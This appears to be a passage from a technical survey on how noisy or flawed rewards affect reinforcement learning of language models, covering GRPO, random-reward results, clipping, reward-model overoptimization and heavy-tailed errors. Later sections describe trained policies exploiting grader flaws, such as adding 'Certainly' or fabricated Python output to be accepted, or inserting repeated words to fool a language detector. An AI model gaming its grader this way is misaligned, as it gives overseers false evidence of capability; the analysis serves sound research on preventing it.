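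Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used programming instead. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP exercises, with 16 responses per exercise and no KL penalty, and scored each program by the share of unit tests it passed. They too reversed the results for whole groups, and they drew new reversals each time an exercise came up. The table gives the percentage-point change in the best validation score compared with training on correct results.

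| Groups reversed | J | Change in best score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.1 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.3 |
| 50% | 0.0 | −30.1 |

The losses are small until $J$ falls below 0.4, then grow quickly. They are uncertain because there were only 90 validation exercises and three to six runs per setting. If each run is scored by the average of two late evaluations instead of its best score, the 95% interval at a 20% reversal rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. In a smaller check on multiple-choice science questions, with one run per setting, the model scored 60.0% after training on correct rewards and 60.3% after training with 30% of groups reversed.

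Even at $J = 0$, when the test results carried no information, the model improved from 48.7% before training to 59.9% at its best. The noise did not affect the penalty for failing to put the program in a code block, so the model could still learn from that penalty. Some of the apparent tolerance to noise may therefore come from learning the format.

### Reversing a whole group and flipping single verdicts

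Reversing a group turns every reward $r$ into $1-r$, which changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens with probability $\eta$, the expected advantage is $(1-2\eta)$ times the true one. The factor $1-2\eta$ is the same $J$ as for independent flips, so the two kinds of noise have the same average effect.

Plesner and colleagues compared errors shared across a group of responses with errors made separately for each response, using an error rate of 10% in Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Reversing the results for whole groups, or the results of one test across a whole group, lowered the best score by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Flipping results separately for each response lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but separate errors lowered the score more in both models.

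Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite. They flipped rewards by question because they thought that flipping them separately for each response would only make the rewards sparser and slow training. They didn't account for groups in which every response is right, which become common as the policy improves. Flipping every reward in such a group leaves the rewards equal, so the error does no harm. But if a grader flips single verdicts with 10% probability, a group of 16 right responses has an 81% chance of containing at least one false rejection. When there is exactly one, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −3.9 although it is as good as the other 15. These errors cancel on average, but until they do, they move the policy in random directions. Plesner and colleagues note that single flips can also change the order of responses within a group, but they caution that the algebra doesn't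 prove which kind of noise is worse for the trained model.

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each verdict independently, which is closer to what a randomly erring grader would do. They trained five small models with a version of GRPO that omits the standard deviation, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, or MATH, a set of competition problems. The table compares three graders, with their false-positive and false-negative rates in the column headings.

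| Model and test | No errors | J = 0.7 (10%, 20%) | J = 0.3 (30%, 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

Across all the settings tested, the loss ranged from 0.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B at $J = 0.3$, to 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at $J = 0.1$. Neither model size nor model family predicts the loss. Qwen3-4B lost 27 points, while Plesner and colleagues found that a larger Qwen3 model lost 2 points at a similar value of $J$.

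Some of the difference may come from the training method. Gupta and Joshi point out that El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes over the data, used a KL penalty and left out *clipping*, a standard limit on how far one update can change the probability of a response. When El Mansouri and colleagues restored clipping in a short test, accuracy with noisy rewards rose by about 6 points. In training without such a limit, random errors are likely to reduce accuracy more than the results of Lv or Plesner suggest.

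### Where tolerance ends

Tolerance certainly ends when $J$ reaches zero. In all three sets of experiments that went that far, useful learning from the verdicts stopped or nearly stopped. More computing power can't help at zero, and below zero it makes the policy worse.

When $J$ is above zero, slower learning can lead to lower accuracy if the number of training steps is fixed. If training stops after 1,410 steps and the noisy run needs three times as many to reach the same accuracy, the resulting model is worse, regardless of what further training would have done. The runs with $J = 0.3$ in Rad and colleagues' experiment are an example.

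With a KL penalty, random errors can lower the final accuracy even when the budget is unlimited. The errors weaken the effect of the reward but not the penalty's pull towards the reference model, so training settles closer to that model than it would with a perfect grader. El Mansouri and colleagues prove this for an idealised form of GRPO, and also that the policy stays better than the reference model as long as $J$ is positive.

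Their derivation gives a simple formula for the version without the standard deviation. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's chance of a right answer and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the trained policy's chance $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\; e^{J/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model is right 30% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, a strong penalty. Training then settles at 76% accuracy with a perfect grader, 68% at $J = 0.8$ and 39% at $J = 0.2$. With the weight of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the formula gives 98% even at $J = 0.2$. Real models don't reach such figures, because the formula assumes that the policy can raise the probability of right answers without limit. It still shows that the penalty matters most when its weight is large compared with $J$. Rad and colleagues find that when $J$ is negative, the penalty prevents the policy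 from collapsing completely, although the policy still ends up worse than the reference model.

Weaker base models tolerate less reward noise. Lv and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, and training collapsed when rewards were reversed for 30% of questions. $J$ was still 0.4, for which the theory predicts only slower progress. They attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning. The arithmetic for hard prompts may explain why this matters, since a model that is seldom right produces few correct responses to reinforce, and the false acceptances outnumber them. The theory also describes the average update, and updates in a real run with small groups can differ greatly from that average.

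Llama-3.1-8B may also be unstable in training for reasons unrelated to the grader. In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, its score peaked at 65.8% with correct test results, then fell to 50.5% by the end of training. Reversing 10% of groups made little difference: the score peaked at 65.1% and ended at 54.2%. A collapse under noise is therefore hard to interpret without a noise-free run of the same length for comparison.

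**The estimate from $J$ is least reliable for real graders, whose errors are seldom random.** El Mansouri and colleagues trained two models on GSM8K with each of two reward models in place of injected flips. One was the reward model with $J = 0.46$. The other was AceMath-7B-RM, which has $J = 0.59$ and seldom accepts wrong answers but rejects many right ones. Based on $J$, training with AceMath should have worked better, but both models scored lower with it. Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% with AceMath and 64.0% with the other reward model, and Qwen3-0.6B reached 70.9% with AceMath and 72.6% with the other.

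$J$ also fails to explain the difference between injected flips and a real reward model's errors. Llama-3.2-1B reached 53.0% with random errors at $J = 0.5$, 11 points less than with the real reward model at $J = 0.46$. Part of the discrepancy may come from the measurement, because the false-positive rates were estimated on correct answers altered by, for instance, changing numbers, and a policy makes other kinds of mistakes. The rest presumably depends on which responses each reward model misjudges, and $J$ does not measure that.

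## Checking when zero-mean noise stops averaging out

Random errors cancel out if the algorithm responds equally to errors in both directions and the grader makes a new error each time. Either condition can fail even when the errors average to zero. Some algorithms respond more strongly to errors in one direction, so symmetric noise biases their updates, and a reward model trained on noisy human judgements can repeat the same error every time it scores the same output.

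### Taking the maximum of noisy estimates

The simplest example comes from *Q-learning*, a method much older than language models. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every action, it moves the estimate for that action towards a target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $Q(s', a')$ is the estimate for action $a'$ in that situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards.

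Suppose the new situation offers ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an error between −1 and +1, with every value equally likely. The errors average to zero, but the largest of the ten is +0.82 on average, and the formula picks the largest. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the general case. With $n$ equally good actions and errors between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, the target is too high by an average of

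$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The bias also accumulates, because an inflated estimate for one situation raises the target for the situation before it. If the errors stayed this large and $\gamma$ were 0.9, the estimates would settle about 7.4 too high in a problem where every action has a true value of zero.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) introduced an algorithm that keeps two sets of estimates learned from different experience. It chooses the action with the highest estimate in one set and takes that action's value from the other. Luck that makes an action look best in the first set doesn't affect its estimate in the second, so the upward bias disappears. The estimate can now be too low, because the chosen action may not be the best one. The paper compared the methods on roulette, where the player can walk away or choose among 170 ways to bet a dollar, each of which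 loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning with a common learning-rate schedule still valued the bets at more than $20. Double Q-learning got close to the true values much sooner.

GRPO doesn't take a maximum over value estimates, so it avoids this bias. But other features of GRPO treat upward and downward errors differently, and these became the subject of a dispute in 2025.

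### Why a random reward should teach nothing

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a grader that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the response. (The first author is not the Shao of *DeepSeekMath*.) After 300 steps of GRPO, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. True rewards raised it by 29.1 points. With random rewards, the accuracy of Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or fell.

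This grader has $J = 0$, and its expected update is zero. Each response $y$ contributes its advantage $A$ times $\nabla \log \pi(y)$, the parameter change that makes it more likely under the policy $\pi$. When the reward is random, $A$ is independent of $y$, and the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values:

$$E[A\,\nabla \log \pi(y)] = E[A]\;E[\nabla \log \pi(y)] = 0$$

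Both factors are zero. The advantages in a group sum to zero, and under a random grader every member has the same expected advantage, so each expected advantage is zero. The second factor, $\sum_y \nabla \pi(y)$, is the total change in the probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Shao and colleagues point out that when a model is usually right, random rewards penalise mostly correct responses as well as rewarding mostly correct ones. Rewarding correct responses therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help such a model. The reward probability also hardly matters, since accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points even when each response had only a 0.1% chance of a reward. At that rate, only about one in 63 groups of 16 responses contains any reward, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the rewarded response an advantage of +3.9.

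Even when the expected update is zero, each update moves the policy, and over hundreds of steps these moves can add up to a large change in a random direction. A single run that ends with higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the updates consistently push accuracy up. The average over many runs is much better evidence.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the algorithms themselves by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B models on random rewards with four methods. Accuracy stayed flat with RLoo and REBEL, which follow the gradient of the expected reward without clipping. It changed considerably with GRPO and its predecessor PPO, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed but made it worse with another.

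A further experiment replaced the language model with a *two-armed bandit*, a problem with only two possible actions, and gave both actions the same average reward. REINFORCE, the plain form of policy-gradient learning, favoured neither action. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start. Memorised answers or hidden reasoning ability can't explain this drift, because a two-action problem involves neither.

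### Rival explanations for the gain

Clipping can produce such a drift. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of responses. With the usual setting, clipping stops these updates from pushing a token (a word or part of a word) up once its probability reaches 1.2 times its starting value, or down once it reaches 0.8 times that value. A token that starts at 0.02 can reach either limit, but one that starts at 0.9 can reach only the lower limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. Equal random pushes up and down therefore cause a small net movement towards tokens that were already likely.

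Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common kind of response happened to be its more accurate one. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python code, which it couldn't run. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If both kinds of response had kept their original accuracy, this change would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, roughly half the total gain.

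Other experiments obtained part of that gain without any training. Making the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15.0 points. The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a "spurious" prompt that improved the score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. In a critique of several reinforcement learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one given a better prompt, such as one containing worked examples. By that standard, much of the 21.4-point gain reflects a low starting score.

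When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, which is evidence that clipping was the cause. Some unclipped runs still improved by chance. In the 2025 version of their paper, they left the exact mechanism open. In a February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and warn that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

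In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree. They repeated the experiment with the same model and similar settings and found that runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that the correction is too small to be a learning signal.

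This calculation isn't decisive, because a small correction can add up over many steps. The unclipped part points in a random direction, so its total over $n$ steps grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, while the total of a correction that always pointed the same way would grow in proportion to $n$. Even if that correction were 17 times smaller at each step, its total would match the unclipped part's after about 17², or 289, steps, roughly the length of the original runs. The improvement without clipping is stronger evidence, because it shows that clipping isn't necessary.

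A second explanation is *contamination*, meaning that the model saw the benchmark's problems and answers in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the idea with newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, and found that only accurate rewards gave steady improvements beyond the base model's abilities. Results in *Spurious Rewards* also support this explanation. On 2025 competition problems, which were newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the true ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

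Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the cause, because a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model also improved on MATH-500. But they acknowledge that both its base model and its teacher show signs of contamination, so this result doesn't settle the question. Their comparison with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is more useful. That model may be contaminated too, but it did not make similar gains, so contamination alone is evidently not enough to produce them.

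They propose model strength instead, and calculate how much advantage the right responses lose when random verdicts replace true ones. In a group of 16 with $n$ right responses, the expected loss is $n(16-n)/16$. It is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so a strong model loses less. However, the loss equals all the advantage that a perfect grader would have given those responses, so their expected advantage is zero however strong the model is. The calculation may explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it can't explain why they improve.

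The most recent evidence supports the idea that the starting model matters. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of one OLMo model on the same stored responses to synthetic arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training on more selective data.

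| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the number of correct responses that happened to receive a reward can't explain the difference. Memorised benchmark answers can't explain all such gains either, because the problems were synthetic.

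The column of best results can mislead, because each entry is the maximum of 16 noisy runs. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, so the other fifteen must have averaged only about 0.4 points for the overall average to be 4.5. Choosing the best run also requires the correct answers, which is information that the random rewards left out. Mao and colleagues also report average gains, which are unstable. Across twelve checkpoints from the later phase, the average change in accuracy under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three.

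None of these explanations is sufficient alone. The bandit experiment shows that GRPO can push a policy towards its existing behaviour. Whether that raises accuracy depends on the model, and Qwen2.5-Math had an unusually useful behaviour that its default prompt didn't fully bring out. Researchers who switched clipping off got different results, so it remains unclear how much of the original gain came from clipping and how much from lucky runs. A developer testing a noisy grader on such a model can also train the model on random rewards, with several seeds, to see how much it improves without useful feedback.

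*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately adds small zero-mean noise to each 0-or-1 reward before GRPO computes the advantages. In a group with both right and wrong responses, the noise has little effect. But if all 16 responses in a group are wrong, ordinary GRPO makes no update, whereas noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 produces advantages of about the usual size, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is now about 0.05. Every such group then moves the policy in a random direction.

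Wei and colleagues prove that the noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged. They report that training with the noise matches ordinary GRPO in about a tenth of the steps and ends 4% higher after a similar amount of training. Their prominent results come from Qwen2.5-7B models, so part of the speed-up may have the same cause as the gains from random rewards.

### How a reward model makes noise permanent

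In all these experiments, the noise was new at each grading. A reward model learned from human judgements behaves differently. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a function $r$ so that the probability of preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

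The developer then trains the policy to obtain a high $r$, with a KL penalty. People's judgements are noisy, but the noise enters only once, when the reward model is fitted. After that, the reward model gives the same response the same score every time.

Suppose two ways of opening a reply are equally good, and annotators compare them 100 times. By luck, they prefer the first 60 times. The fitted difference in reward is $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. A split at least this uneven occurs about 6% of the time, so it would appear in about 28 of 500 pairs of equally good features.

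If the policy used both openings equally often before training and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the policy with the highest penalised reward uses the first opening $(60/40)^{10}$, or about 58, times as often as the second. If the developer had asked new annotators at every training step, their preferences would have balanced out and training would have favoured neither opening. A larger set of comparisons reduces this kind of chance error, but any error that remains stays in the reward model.

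### Choosing among fixed errors

Fixed errors do the most damage when something selects for high scores. If 1,000 responses each have a fixed error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the errors average to about zero, but the largest is about +3.2.

Now let the true quality of the responses vary just as much, independently of the errors. The score is quality plus error, and the top score is about 4.6 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half of the 4.6. The winning response has a true quality of about 2.3, although the best response in the set has a quality of about 3.2. In general, if $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the errors and $\sigma_q^2$ that of quality, the share of the top score that is error is

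$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_q^2}$$

If the grader draws a new error each time, the developer can reduce this share by grading every response repeatedly and averaging the scores. Averaging doesn't help if the errors are fixed, because each response gets the same score every time.

| Gradings averaged | Error's share of top score, new errors | True quality of winner, new errors | Error's share of top score, fixed errors | True quality of winner, fixed errors |
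|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.3 | 50% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 9% | 3.1 | 50% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.2 | 50% | 2.3 |

Picking the highest-scoring response is enough to cause this inflation, even without training. Training on the same scores also favours responses with positive errors at every step.

Van Hasselt's idea works here as a check. A developer can fit two reward models to separate sets of comparisons, choose the top response with the first, and score it with the second. If their errors are independent, the second model's score will average 2.3 instead of 4.6, which reveals the inflation. The check won't find a better response, and it will miss any error that both models make.

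### When more optimisation lowers quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effect of stronger optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the true reward. They fitted smaller proxy reward models to the gold model's labels on pairs of responses, then optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning or by generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score (*best-of-n*). As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

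They measured how far optimisation had gone by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Simple curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the size of the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and further optimisation reduces it.

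The example with 1,000 responses can't produce such a fall. When errors are independent and normal, and quality is normal with the same variance, the best policy for a given $d$ gains $d$ in quality and $d$ in error, however large $d$ becomes. Half the apparent gain is therefore real, and $\beta = 0$. A positive $\beta$ shows that the errors get worse in some way as the policy moves away from its starting point.

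These experiments used language models that are now several generations old, so the points at which their scores peaked are of little use for a current system. Later studies found the same general pattern under different conditions. The original experiments treated the gold model's labels as correct, whereas human labels contain mistakes, so a 2023 replication added label noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. In some cases the decline began before training had completed one pass through the data.

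Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score reached at a given KL distance. In their experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping training earlier. Whether a penalty can do better depends partly on how large the rarest errors are.

### Rare, enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed this question in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows. The normal distribution is *light-tailed*, and an error more than 6 standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in a billion draws. With heavy tails, an error hundreds of times larger than usual is rare but not negligible.

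A KL penalty penalizes the policy for making rare responses common. If the responses with the largest errors start with probability $q$ and the policy raises it to $p$, the divergence is roughly $p \ln(p/q)$. This grows only logarithmically as $q$ shrinks, so the penalty is small even for extremely rare responses. The outcome depends on whether the error grows faster than the penalty as responses get rarer.

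Suppose errors have a heavy tail, with a $1/t^2$ chance of exceeding a large value $t$, and the policy can diverge from the starting policy by at most 0.1. It can put 1.2% of its probability on errors above 1,000, which adds at least 12 to the average reward, or 0.47% on errors above 1,000,000, which adds at least 4,700. This gain has no upper limit, yet true quality barely moves because the remaining responses are practically unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in general, heavy-tailed errors let a policy obtain an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small divergence without being any better than the starting policy. Raising the penalty's weight doesn't help, because a large enough error can always outweigh the penalty.

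With standard normal errors, the same divergence of 0.1 can raise the average error by at most 0.45. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the best policy under a KL penalty improves in true quality, and weakening the penalty increases the improvement. The result depends on independence, because a light-tailed error that is larger for bad responses can still make the policy worse.

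They also examined the scores of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. The errors more plausibly depended on the response, for instance because the proxy had been trained on few responses of the kind that optimisation favoured. Future reward sources could still be heavy-tailed, particularly if they measure an unbounded quantity such as money or clicks.

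A grader that only accepts or rejects, scoring answers 1 or 0, can't make an error larger than 1. This removes the heavy-tail problem, but training can still exploit a wrong answer that always passes. Gupta and Joshi observe that developers often treat the proxy as exact when a program checks the answers, and they cite one project that described exact matching as unhackable.

### What averaging several reward models removes

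If a reward model makes the same error each time it scores a response, a developer can still reduce the error by training several reward models, an *ensemble*, and averaging their scores. Averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs between models. The table continues the example of 1,000 responses, using the averaged scores.

| Reward models | Error's share of the top score | True quality of the winner |
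|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 2.3 |
| Five, with independent errors | 17% | 3.0 |
| Five, with half the error variance in common | 38% | 2.6 |
| Any large number, with half in common | 33% | 2.6 |

Averaging five models removes most of the problem if their errors are independent. But if half the error variance is common to all the models, the error's share cannot fall below a third, however many are averaged.

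*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of reward models and 25% of the labels flipped. It scored each response by either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, so a response needed high scores from all or nearly all the models to do well. For best-of-n, this almost eliminated the decline in the gold score and improved the final result by up to 70%. For reinforcement learning, an ensemble reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

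The models in such an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons and differ only in their random starting values or the order of the data. If 60 of 100 annotators happened to prefer one opening, every model learns from the same 60–40 split. An ensemble can remove differences that arise during fitting, but it can't be relied on to remove chance errors in the labels unless the models learn from different comparisons.

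Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, finding that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could give very different scores once optimisation had changed the policy's responses. Ensembles performed better than single models, especially when their members had been pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. This is expected, because separate pretraining makes the members' errors less alike, so averaging cancels more of them.

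But some faults remained even then, because all the models had the same error. For example, when the researchers optimised an assistant for helpfulness, it increasingly wrote its answers as lists. Every reward model in the ensemble gave lists higher scores, so using the average or the lowest score did not discourage lists.

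## Predicting whether the policy will find and repeat an error

Grader B accepts every response that contains a stock phrase, and 1% of the untrained policy's responses contain it. Whether the phrase will spread also depends on how much reward an honest attempt earns by comparison and how quickly training can make a rare behaviour common.

### A simple growth model

Suppose the policy has only two behaviours, writing the phrase and making an honest attempt, and let $p$ be the share of responses with the phrase. The *log-odds* of the phrase, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, are negative while the phrase is the rarer behaviour and zero when the two are equally common. In the simplest model of training, the log-odds rise at a rate equal to the difference between the average rewards:

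$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = r_{\text{phrase}} - r_{\text{honest}}$$

The phrase always earns 1.0, and an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average because 30% of attempts are right. The log-odds of the phrase rise by the difference, 0.7, per unit of time. The phrase starts at 1% of responses, so its log-odds have to rise by ln(99), or about 4.6, to reach 50%. This takes ln(99)/0.7, or about 6.6 units of time. After another 6.6 units, the phrase makes up 99% of responses.

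If 95% of honest attempts were correct, the difference in reward would be only 0.05, and the phrase would need about 92 units to catch up. So the same grader is much safer with a policy that can already do the task.

These figures assume that the success rate of honest attempts stays fixed, but training also improves it. Suppose the log-odds of a right answer among honest attempts rise by $k$ per unit of time. As honest attempts approach 100% success, the phrase's reward advantage shrinks to zero, so its log-odds can rise by at most ln(1/0.3)/$k$, or about 1.2/$k$, in total, however long training lasts. If $k$ is above 0.26, this limit is below the 4.6 the phrase needs.

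The policy is less likely to settle on a trigger phrase that works only some of the time. If the phrase gets a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its average reward is 0.5, and honest attempts at the task average more once their success rate passes 50%.

| Improvement of honest attempts | Phrase always pays | Phrase pays half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None ($k = 0$) | Draws level after 6.6 units | Draws level after 23 units |
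| Slow ($k = 0.1$) | Draws level after 7.5 units | Peaks at 2.4% of responses, then declines |
| Fast ($k = 1$) | Levels off at 3.3% of responses | Peaks at 1.1% of responses, then declines |

So an exploitable error is most dangerous when the task is hard to learn and the trigger is easy.

### Why rare behaviours grow more slowly

In this model the starting frequency matters little. A phrase that began at one in a million would take 20 units to become as common as the alternative, only three times as long as one that began at 1%. Ordinary training is much less favourable to rare behaviours.

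A language model gives each possible output a score and converts the scores to probabilities with the *softmax* function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse what plain gradient training does to such scores. In their simplest case, where outputs share no features, the score $z$ of an output with probability $p$ changes at the rate

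$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p\,(r - \bar{r})$$

where $r - \bar{r}$ is the output's advantage. Because of the factor $p$, a rare output's score barely moves, however well the output pays.

In this model, with two behaviours, the log-odds rise at $2p(1-p)$ times the difference in reward. The phrase takes about 77 units of time to become as likely as the other behaviour if it starts at 1%, and about 714,000 if it starts at one in a million. The rarer start therefore takes about 9,000 times as long, compared with three times as long in the first model.

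Even this assumes that the algorithm uses the exact average effect of every behaviour. In practice it learns only from the responses it samples. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million occurs 0.26 times, on average, in 256,000 samples (1,000 steps of 256 responses). If its probability stayed the same, about 77% of such runs would never sample it.

Real training probably lies between the two models. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantage of the only accepted response in a group and partly makes up for its rarity. A language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rewarding the phrase on one problem can make it more likely on others. A trigger that works on every problem has many more chances to be reinforced than one that works on a single problem.

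Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently rare outputs have almost no effect for a limited time, but the guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. In a simple case with rewards between −1 and 1, the outputs that the grader misjudges must start with a combined probability below about 1 in 2 million to keep their effect on the policy under one percentage point for one unit of time. For two units, the limit is about 1 in 50 billion.

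### Delay, plateau and collapse

In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues studied policies that could learn both the task and the error. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four responses to each of 64 problems per step. A program could check every sum exactly, so they could plant a known error in the grader and still track the true reward.

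They distinguish four outcomes. In *ideal* training, the grader makes almost no errors and accuracy rises as it should. In *delay*, accuracy rises more slowly but reaches a similar level. In a *plateau*, accuracy improves but stops well short of the level reached with an error-free grader. In *collapse*, accuracy eventually falls, often to almost zero.

The table gives the share of test problems that each trained model solved on one attempt.

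| Grader during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
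| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false positives did far more damage than the random ones, even though the random grader accepted half of all wrong answers. When the grader tolerated near misses, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. It then accepted almost every response in almost every group, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

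The plateaus may reflect even less learning than they appear to. Untrained Qwen3-1.7B solved 53.3% of the problems when the sampling temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.6, which makes the model choose its likelier words more often. Part of the rise from 20.6% to 64.3% could therefore come from the model concentrating on answers it was already likely to give.

Systematic false negatives mostly caused delay, even in an extreme case. One grader rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words, which confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. As with Grader D's fractions, the policy can still learn the task as long as the grader accepts another way of writing the correct answer. If a grader rejects every answer to a class of problems, the policy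 learns nothing from them.

The effect of combining errors could not be predicted from either error alone. One grader rejected English answers and accepted wrong answers in other languages if they contained "Certainly". This only delayed Qwen's learning, because a model answering in Chinese rarely writes "Certainly", but OLMo collapsed completely.

### Why one word stalls training and another destroys it

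The graders for "Certainly" and "python" follow the same rule, but the two words appear in different kinds of answers. Models trained with the "Certainly" grader began with "Certainly!" and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Models trained with the "python" grader wrote something resembling a Python program and made up its output. For the problem 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, one such response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

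Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$. If $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that an error-free grader would give response $y$, then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

The conditional advantage is positive if responses with the trigger are better than average before training, and negative if they are worse. Grader B's phrase appears only in wrong answers, while the policy is right 29.7% of the time overall, so the phrase's conditional advantage is about −0.30 before dividing by the standard deviation.

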